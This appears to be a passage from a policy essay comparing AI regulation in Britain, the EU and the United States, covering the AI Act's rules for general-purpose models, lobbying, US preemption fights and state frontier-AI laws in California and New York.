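The United Kingdom is the best comparison. It left the EU before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and it depends heavily on American models despite DeepMind's presence in London. Instead of passing a general AI law, it set up a testing body in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute, with over a hundred technical experts.

The institute examines leading models with the developers' consent. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls the institute's work "invaluable" but lists ten gaps in the country's protection. For example, the institute cannot demand access to a model before its release, and no dedicated AI law lets an authority require companies to report incidents. The committee wants legislation that includes a duty on developers to prevent harm.

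British ministers have given several reasons for not legislating. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, claimed at the Labour Party's 2026 conference that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he had overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit, but the law does not ban it from developing a model.

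Narayan made a better argument in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Narayan recalled that Britain's early child labour laws achieved little until it appointed factory inspectors in 1833. On this view, a state needs people who understand the technology before new laws can do much good. This is a reasonable defence of building the institute first, but a weaker reason for leaving it without legal powers, since the inspectors of 1833 had laws to enforce.

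The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a more practical reason in a BBC interview on 6 December. He said Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed its own AI law, and he rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). Officials also fear that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

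The risk that developers will stay away depends on how much they would lose by doing so. The EU has about 450 million people and the United Kingdom nearly 70 million, so the EU can take a risk that the United Kingdom might not. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the Centre for the Governance of AI found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the United Kingdom and 11% in the EU. The gap is fairly small, considering that only the EU has a general AI law, but the figures do not show what would happen if a smaller market passed a similar law.

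The British government has also begun to seek some binding powers. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, leaving the details to later regulations and consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith, who opposes the amendment, argues that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and punish those that refuse. The amendment could apply to a developer if a power company or data centre relied on its model. It would be much narrower than the AI Act, but it is in tension with Reynolds's claim that no country can regulate frontier AI on its own.

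Britain shares several of the supposed European motives but has not passed a general AI law. The costs of such a law would fall mainly on foreign developers there too. There is also public pressure. In a House of Lords debate in June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as calling the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". Dependence on American technology has, if anything, made ministers more cautious.

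A British government with a parliamentary majority can legislate more easily than the EU can, so a lack of legal power does not stop it from passing an AI law. The more important differences are probably the size of the market and the consequences of doing nothing. Without the AI Act, companies in the EU might eventually have faced 27 sets of national rules, whereas companies in Britain face one set of existing rules even without an AI law.

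### How far elected legislatures led

Elected politicians were calling for an AI law well before the Commission proposed one. Von der Leyen promised legislation in 2019, while seeking Parliament's support for her appointment, and Parliament formally asked for a legal framework in October 2020. But the Commission chose the legal basis, the product-safety model and the levels of risk, and Parliament and the Council then made large changes. The AI Act was therefore the work of an executive as well as democratic legislatures. The Commission does have some democratic backing, because Parliament elects its president, approves the other commissioners and can dismiss them all.

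In Britain, a committee of MPs is asking for an AI law, but ministers are refusing to propose a general one. In both Britain and the EU, the executive largely decided whether a bill appeared. British ministers could fund a testing institute and negotiate privately with the laboratories while they waited. The European Commission had far less money for such alternatives, and its main job is to propose laws.

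## How rules for general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, regulated uses of AI. Heavy duties applied only to systems with a listed purpose, such as sorting job applicants. A model such as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, had no single purpose, so it was unclear how the draft applied to it. Parliament and the Council added rules for such models over the next three years, and three governments tried to remove most of them in the last weeks of the negotiations.

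### The Council's drafts of 2021 and 2022

The Council at first moved to exempt general-purpose AI. In November 2021, Slovenia held the Council's presidency, which rotates among member states every six months and drafts the Council's compromises. Slovenia's text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), treated a general-purpose system as having no intended purpose, so selling one would trigger none of the Act's requirements.

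France took over the EU Council presidency in January 2022, reversed the previous approach and proposed requirements for general-purpose systems. National officials discussed the French text on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Czech presidency completed the work that autumn.

The Czech version, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), covered general-purpose systems that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. These systems would have to meet an adapted form of the high-risk requirements, but only once the Commission had set out the details in an implementing act, a type of secondary rule over which member states keep considerable control. The Commission would have had up to 18 months after the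 law entered into force to adopt that act. A provider could avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse.

The governments' ambassadors unanimously backed this text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. The Council's first rules for general-purpose AI were therefore not a reaction to ChatGPT.

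### Parliament's Article 28b

Parliament had not yet settled its position, so it could react. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying AI that writes complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many activities that are not risky at all. Parliament instead wrote separate duties for "foundation models", a term from a Stanford University paper for models that are trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. It adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

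Parliament's new Article 28b would have applied to every foundation model, however customers used it. It would have required developers to show how they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Unlike the Council, Parliament put the requirements directly into the law and applied them to the model before anyone had built it into a product.

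Article 28b did not separate the most powerful models from the rest. That idea appears in the *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), an April draft that defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources above "a very high threshold". By October the negotiators were considering a top tier of "very capable" models that outside auditors would check regularly. The Future Society, a non-profit, estimated that about ten providers would fall into it. Another suggestion, according to Reuters' *Generative AI a stumbling block in EU legislation talks* (2023), was to draw the line at 45 million users, the number the EU already used to identify the largest online platforms. A top tier was politically attractive because negotiators could limit strict duties to a few large companies and spare nearly everyone else.

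### The paper by France, Germany and Italy

The talks had gone fairly smoothly until the economy ministers of France, Germany and Italy met in Rome on 30 October 2023. Sources told Reuters that France persuaded the other two there to support self-regulation for foundation models. At a negotiating session soon afterwards, Parliament's team left early when France and Germany wanted the planned rules withdrawn. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as he left the room he would have given the law "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing.

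On 18 November 2023, Italy, France and Germany circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a two-page "non-paper", the EU's term for an informal statement of position. The three governments supported the Act as a whole but argued that the danger comes from how people apply AI, not from the underlying technology. They accepted rules for general-purpose systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. For the models underneath, they rejected "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

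The only mandatory part was a model card, a document that developers would publish for each foundation model. It would describe the model's capabilities and limits, following industry best practice. The governments' examples of its contents were the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and the authority would publish suspected violations.

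The proposal would have imposed no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the problem, the EU could have created a system of sanctions, but only after an observation period and a study of what had gone wrong. This made the proposal slightly stronger than a voluntary pledge, but for several years a developer that published a poor model card, or none, would have risked only bad publicity.

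The governments also opposed a two-tier system, even though lighter rules for smaller developers would have helped Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they worried that customers would trust European models less if only the large, mostly American providers had to meet the stricter standard. The German digital minister, Volker Wissing, gave a broader reason in Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), saying that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted "to play in the top AI league worldwide".

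A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, warned in an open letter that self-regulation would probably fall far short of what safety required. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, also criticised self-regulation. Another meeting on 27 November ended without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

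### Why three large states could not block the law

The AI Act needed a qualified majority in the Council, which meant 15 of the 27 governments (55%), representing 65% of the EU's population. In 2023, Germany had about 19% of the population, France 15% and Italy 13%, or 47% together. If all three had voted against it, the other 24 governments would have made up 89% of the member states but only 53% of the population, 12 points short of the population threshold.

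The law could still have passed, because the EU treaties also require a blocking group to have at least four members. If only three governments withhold support, a law passes even if the countries backing it fall short of the required share of the EU's population. This stops the three largest countries from blocking laws on their own.

France, Germany and Italy were thus one government short of a veto. Any fourth country would have been enough, even Malta, which has about 0.1% of the population. It would only have had to abstain, since an abstention has the same effect as a no under this rule. France and Italy had 28% of the population, so without Germany they would have needed at least two more countries with about 7% between them.

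The three governments could more practically threaten to delay the law than to vote against it. Spain chaired the Council until the end of December, and Belgium would then have had only a couple of months before the campaign for the European elections of June 2024. Reuters reported that the law might be shelved if the negotiators missed that window. Governments in the Council also prefer not to outvote the bloc's largest members, particularly on a law those members will have to help enforce. But the three governments said they wanted an AI Act, and if they held out too long they could have lost the parts they supported.

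### What companies asked for

Much of the evidence on lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that opposes corporate influence on EU law. Its *Byte by byte* (2023) draws on company papers obtained through freedom of information requests and a count of declared meetings. By the time of the study, senior Commission officials had reported 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics or research institutes. The group later put the corporate share for 2023 at 78%, lower than the 87% implied by these numbers. Meeting counts are evidence of access but don't establish whether the meetings changed any official's mind.

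The company papers are better evidence, because they show what each company wanted:

- Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. In October it argued that the rules should cover only the most capable models.
- Google wanted duties only for the most capable models in high-risk uses, and later asked negotiators to reject the top tier altogether.
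- Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles, laid out like the negotiators' working text.
- OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would leave the EU if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat.

The US government joined in as well. In August 2023 it suggested that experts overseeing foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent.

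American companies agreed that the law should focus on applications, but they had no common position on tiers. Microsoft preferred Parliament's text to the Council's, which it thought would treat too many harmless systems as high-risk.

The European developers had much better access to their own governments. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after its founding, when it was still tiny. President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral and Dust, another French AI start-up, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Stanislas Polu, Dust's founder, later wrote that he could "say something one week" and see the highest level of the state announce something based on it the next. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including one with Chancellor Olaf Scholz.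 It argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications rather than models, which became the German government's position.

Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in office, he said "we need more regulation", even if Europe and the United States ended up with different rules. A year later he helped organise an open letter from 150 European companies, which warned of disproportionate costs for developers of foundation models. French senators criticised his conflict of interest.

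In February 2024, after the deal on the AI Act, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. The question was reasonable given the timing, but nothing in the published documents shows that the two companies coordinated. Mistral had reason enough of its own to lobby, and it opposed a tiered system, while Microsoft wanted rules only for the top tier.

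The similar wording of the company papers and the three-country paper is good evidence that the lobbying had some effect. Ministers were probably easy to persuade, though, because the German economy ministry was already looking for a more visible role in AI in April 2023, and the French and German governments wanted a European competitor to OpenAI.

### The deal of December 2023

Spain combined the three governments' idea of a code with binding rules. Its draft of 28 November, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), put duties for models into the law and let companies show compliance by following a code of practice approved by the Commission. Companies that did not follow the code would have to prove compliance another way. According to a footnote, a reference to model cards was planned. The draft also created the AI Office to supervise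 the models.

The final round began on 6 December, and the negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December after about 36 hours of talks. The outcome combined parts of several earlier texts:

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three-country paper, November 2023 | Final AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Duties for all foundation models, with more for generative ones | One set of rules for all | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, with more for those with systemic risk |
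| Risk assessment | All developers address risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy | Model card reports tests for bias and security | Only developers of models with systemic risk assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Outside checks | Independent experts named as a method of assessment | A public body could check model cards | Developers evaluate their own models; the AI Office can investigate |
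| Training data | Summary of copyrighted material, for generative models | No specific duty | Summary of all training content, for every general-purpose model |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines |

Parliament's biggest loss was on risk assessment. A developer below the threshold does not have to examine what its model might do to people's rights or to democracy, and mainly has to document the model and respect copyright. Developers of free and open-source models have even fewer duties unless the models pose systemic risk. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), they only have to comply with copyright rules and publish a summary of the training data. This suited Mistral, which has many open models.

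The Act requires a summary of all kinds of training content for every general-purpose model. This is more than Parliament had asked for, and Microsoft, Google and Meta had objected even to Parliament's narrower version. Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents, which Article 28b did not require.

Negotiators also tightened the threshold for the top tier in the last days. Spain's draft presumed that a model had the most advanced capabilities if its training used more than 10^26 operations, and set a separate test of 10,000 business users. The final Act lowered the computing threshold to 10^25 and left the number of business users as one factor the Commission can consider. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory counted only GPT-4 above the new threshold, though Google's largest Gemini model was probably above it too. A computing threshold of 10^26 would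 probably have covered no model then on the market.

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that big technology companies and the two European start-ups had "successfully captured" the process. It points out that the start-ups' leaders were content with the final Act, which Arthur Mensch of Mistral called "perfectly manageable" and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha called "fine". The claim holds up fairly well for smaller models, which escaped most of the duties Parliament wanted, but it is too strong for the largest ones. France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding duties for models, a two-tier system and immediate penalties. The final Act includes binding duties, two tiers and penalties, although fines for model developers started later than the duties.

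No blocking group formed, and the ambassadors of all 27 governments endorsed the text on 2 February 2024. Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, which was slightly more support than Parliament's own version had received. The Council adopted it unanimously on 21 May and announced that the Act could "set a global standard". Crum (2025) quotes this statement in *Brussels effect or experimentalism* and finds the Act "very procedural". This description fits the rules for the largest models, which require developers to assess and reduce risks but do not set how much risk is acceptable.

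### What the dispute reveals about motives

The dispute supports the political-economy explanation, in which governments regulate domestic producers more lightly. France had drafted requirements for general-purpose systems in 2022, before Mistral existed, but led the opposition to rules for models about six months after the company was founded. Most other governments had no such company to protect. Fortune (2023) reported that France, Germany and Italy were resisting other EU countries as well as Parliament.

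France's change of position was smaller than it looks. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* calls the paper a "U-turn", but the Council's 2022 text had dealt with systems that might serve high-risk purposes, and France, Germany and Italy still accepted rules for general-purpose systems in 2023. They mainly objected to rules for the models themselves, which Parliament had added in the meantime. Italy's position is harder to explain because it had no developer comparable to Mistral or Aleph Alpha. Italian ministers may have cared more about industrial cooperation with France and Germany, or may have found the argument about applications convincing.

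The case that values were the main motive is weaker, at least for this part of the Act. Parliament did want developers to protect fundamental rights and democracy, and its large majority in June 2023 suggests that support for this went beyond a few specialists. But negotiators dropped the broad duty to assess risks to rights and democracy for most models, while keeping requirements for evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity for the most powerful ones. The resulting rules look more like safety regulation for a few very large developers than general protection of rights.

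Majone's theory that the Commission regulates to enlarge its own role explains less about where these rules came from. The rules gave the Commission direct power over the world's leading AI developers, but it had not asked for that power in 2021. Breton's later opposition to self-regulation fits the theory better, because by then the Commission had more to gain from binding rules.

Digital sovereignty does not help to explain who took which side, because both sides appealed to it. The three governments wanted European companies to "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI", and the companies warned in their open letter that the Act would endanger Europe's technological sovereignty. Supporters of the Act had used the same goal to argue for regulation.

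Binding duties probably survived more because of the EU's procedures than because of any of these motives. The three governments needed a fourth to block the law and Parliament's agreement to change it. Parliament would not accept a code of conduct alone, and nearly everyone wanted a law before the elections. A French or German government writing a national AI law at the time would have faced fewer obstacles to settling for model cards.

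## Why the US Congress has not passed a comparable law

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but very few get a vote. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act gave Parliament and the Council one text to work on. Nobody in Washington can put a single draft before Congress in that way. Each bill competes with the others for the attention of committee chairs and party leaders, who can block it by not acting on it.

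Congress has legislated on AI in small pieces. Stanford HAI counts 25 AI-related laws in the United States between 2016 and 2025, more than in any other G20 country. A narrow law on deepfakes counts the same as a general AI law, so the total is a poor guide to how strictly a country regulates.

### Where bills stall

A bill starts in committee, and no single committee is responsible for AI. In the House of Representatives, Energy and Commerce covers consumer protection, Judiciary covers copyright and liability, and Science covers research and technical standards. Chairs decide which bills their committees take up, and party leaders decide which approved bills reach the floor. Even a bill with broad support can stall at either point. In 2022 Energy and Commerce approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi never scheduled a floor vote, after officials in California,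 her home state, objected that the bill would override the state's privacy law. In 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but House leaders never brought it to a floor vote.

Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 of the 100 votes. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so a general AI law needs support from both. This formal requirement is not much harder to meet than that of the Council of the EU, where passing a law takes the support of governments representing 65% of the EU's population. But unlike those governments, senators belong to two parties competing for control of the chamber, so the minority can gain from denying the majority a success, even on a bill that some of its own members like.

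Views on AI itself do not split strictly along party lines. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that an independent body license the most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told their subcommittee in May that he favoured a licensing agency. The Senate never voted on the plan.

### Industry, China and preemption

Companies have become the largest group of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. Stanford HAI counts 5 witnesses in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry witnesses made up 13% of the total in the 2017–2018 Congress, though that share is based on a small number of people. They made up 37% in the Congress that began in 2025, or about 38 witnesses that year, while the academic share fell to 15%. Some of the increase is unsurprising, because companies now build most frontier models and know them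 best.

Access of this kind is unlikely to be the main reason Congress has not acted. Companies and trade associations also had the great majority of the AI meetings that senior Commission officials reported in 2023, and the EU passed the AI Act anyway. Public hearings and private meetings are not equivalent, but the comparison does not suggest that industry had less access in Brussels. Lobbyists who want no law have an easier job in Washington, where they need to persuade only one committee chair, or 41 senators, to block a bill. In Brussels, they could weaken the text but had little chance of stopping it.

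The industry is also divided. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with over $100 million. The fund supports candidates who favour light national rules, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards.

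Opponents of regulation often argue that it would help China, and this argument has influence in the White House. According to CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an annotated edition of a presidential order on AI, former White House AI adviser David Sacks reportedly persuaded Donald Trump to withdraw an earlier draft by warning that it would slow the United States down in the race with China. But Chinese developers also have binding rules, so competition with them is a better reason to keep American rules cheap and quick to follow than to have none.

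The hardest dispute is over preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. Developers want one national rulebook instead of up to 50. Most Democrats would accept that only in exchange for strong federal rules, which many Republicans oppose. Some Republicans also dislike Washington overruling their states.

The EU could prevent similar fragmentation only by writing common rules. Congress can also bar state AI rules without replacing them with federal ones, and it nearly did so in 2025.

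### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill. The ban would have covered most state laws that specifically regulated AI models or automated decisions. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, later said she had not known about the ban and would have voted against the bill if she had.

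Republicans chose a budget bill because Congress can pass one through a procedure called reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Every provision in such a bill must have a more than incidental effect on federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state AI laws would fail that test, so Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban so that states would have to pause their AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new broadband funding.

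Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the ban, and 17 Republican governors did the same. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had a particular interest because her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she agreed on a compromise with Cruz. The ban would last five years and would exempt laws on child safety and on the use of a person's likeness, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said that almost any such law burdens AI, so the condition could cancel the exemptions. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, and early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

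The ban had more support than the final vote reflected. Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had clearly lost, and many of his colleagues had been ready to pass it as part of the larger bill. Republicans had 53 seats and the Democrats were united, so four Republican defectors were enough to defeat it.

### The December 2025 order

Some Republicans repeatedly tried and failed to attach a moratorium to bills that Congress had to pass, according to *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025). On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. According to Stanford HAI, the order told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. It also tied some federal funding to whether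 states avoided conflicting laws. It left states free to legislate on child safety, data centre infrastructure and their own purchases of AI.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with the federal laws on airlines and vehicle emissions, in which Congress set the uniform standard. The task force has to pursue a uniform standard through lawsuits and coordination between agencies, and until a court rules, companies must still obey the state law.

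The Justice Department joined one such case in Colorado. A 2024 law there would require developers and users of AI to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring, and xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, before it could take effect on 30 June. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department argues that the law itself compels discrimination by race and sex, violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggests that the case may start a wider effort to preempt state laws through the courts. But the equal protection argument would help little against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which deal with catastrophic accidents and misuse. To challenge those, the government would need a different argument, such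 as that they interfere with interstate commerce.

The order does not seem to have deterred state lawmakers. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that both Republican and Democratic legislators planned to keep passing AI laws. In Congress, the Democratic senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to stop the administration from spending federal money on the order.

### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the main bipartisan attempt at a bargain. Their draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026) and extend a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information until fiscal year 2035 (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt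 States for 3 Years*, 2026).

The bipartisan draft's three-year preemption would restrict states much less than the ten-year ban, because it is shorter and leaves more room for laws on how people use AI. But it would probably affect state laws on frontier developers most, since those regulate development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected that the draft does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

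By September, lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI, but there was no quick way to pass a law, according to McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) expected Congress to pass at most a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs before the November elections.

The most sweeping proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced that month. It would outlaw AI that far surpasses human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits, Reason magazine reported in November 2026. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The AI Act has no comparable provisions and lets companies build models of any capability if they manage the risks. The Sanders-Casar bill has almost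 no chance of getting 60 votes in the Senate, let alone Trump's signature. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January. They will then choose the committee chairs, which gives them power over hearings and which bills advance. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) suggests that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

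The new majority will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto what it passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees room for a light law that both sides could accept. That may be too hopeful, because such a law would almost certainly have to settle preemption, and Democrats have less reason to give up strict state laws now that they can block a federal override on their own. Oversight is more likely, since a committee can hold hearings without 60 Senate votes or the president's consent.

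### California and New York

State legislatures passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020, according to Stanford HAI. California passed 20 of them. By the end of the year, only Missouri and Rhode Island had never passed one. The count includes only laws that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", so the real number is probably higher. Most of these laws deal with particular uses, such as mental health chatbots, but California and New York have also legislated on frontier developers.

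California's legislature passed its first attempt, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks.

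Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill singled out models by cost and size, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He feared it would give the public a "false sense of security". France, Germany and Italy had made much the same argument in 2023 against the AI Act's rules for models. Newsom also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

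A group of experts that Newsom had commissioned reported in June 2025. They warned of dangers that included biological and nuclear misuse, and recommended transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. He signed SB 53, which follows that approach, in September 2025. It too selects models by the computing power used in training, so the threshold was probably not his main problem with SB 1047. The duties had changed much more:

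| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Governor's veto, September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Safety plan | Written protocol and outside audits | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers register with the state and publish a safety framework |
| Release of models | Not allowed if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published transparency report | Allowed, with a published transparency report |
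| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have prohibited some releases and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 before she signed it in December. The final law covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the state's public records law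 doesn't apply to the incident reports, so the public may never see them.

New York is still building the office that will supervise developers. The office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's own law, SB 315, starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

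These laws are much weaker than the European rules. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets the state test a model or order it off the market, as the Commission now can. The fines are also far smaller. For a company with OpenAI's annualised revenue in early 2026, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be about $750 million, while California could fine it $1 million for a violation.

California passed an AI law even though it has more to lose than anywhere else if AI developers leave. The theory that governments spare their own producers therefore can't fully explain why Congress hasn't passed one, though it helps explain the veto of SB 1047 and the lighter duties that followed. Procedure probably explains much of the rest, since one party controls California's legislature and governorship, and most bills there need only a simple majority.

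California can also protect whistleblowers whom the EU can't easily protect. Many of the people who would first notice a dangerous model work in San Francisco and its suburbs, and SB 53 bars their employers from retaliating if they report it. But Congress could override the law at any time by passing a preemption statute.

### Federal control without a statute

Meanwhile, the Trump administration has begun to control the release of frontier models without a new law. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The system relies on an executive order of 2 June 2026 and a framework that the administration had still not published in mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, who can see it, or whether a participating company may still share its models with foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that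 the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

The order is public and requires the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic intelligence, to judge how good a model is at hacking. Officials develop the tests and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" through a classified process, and the NSA's director decides whether a model meets it. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The earlier draft had a 90-day period.

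CNAS researchers point out that the order deals only with cyber risks, leaving out biological ones, and doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order also sets no date by which a model must go from trusted partners to the public, so the government and a developer could keep it among those partners indefinitely.

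Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from accessing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

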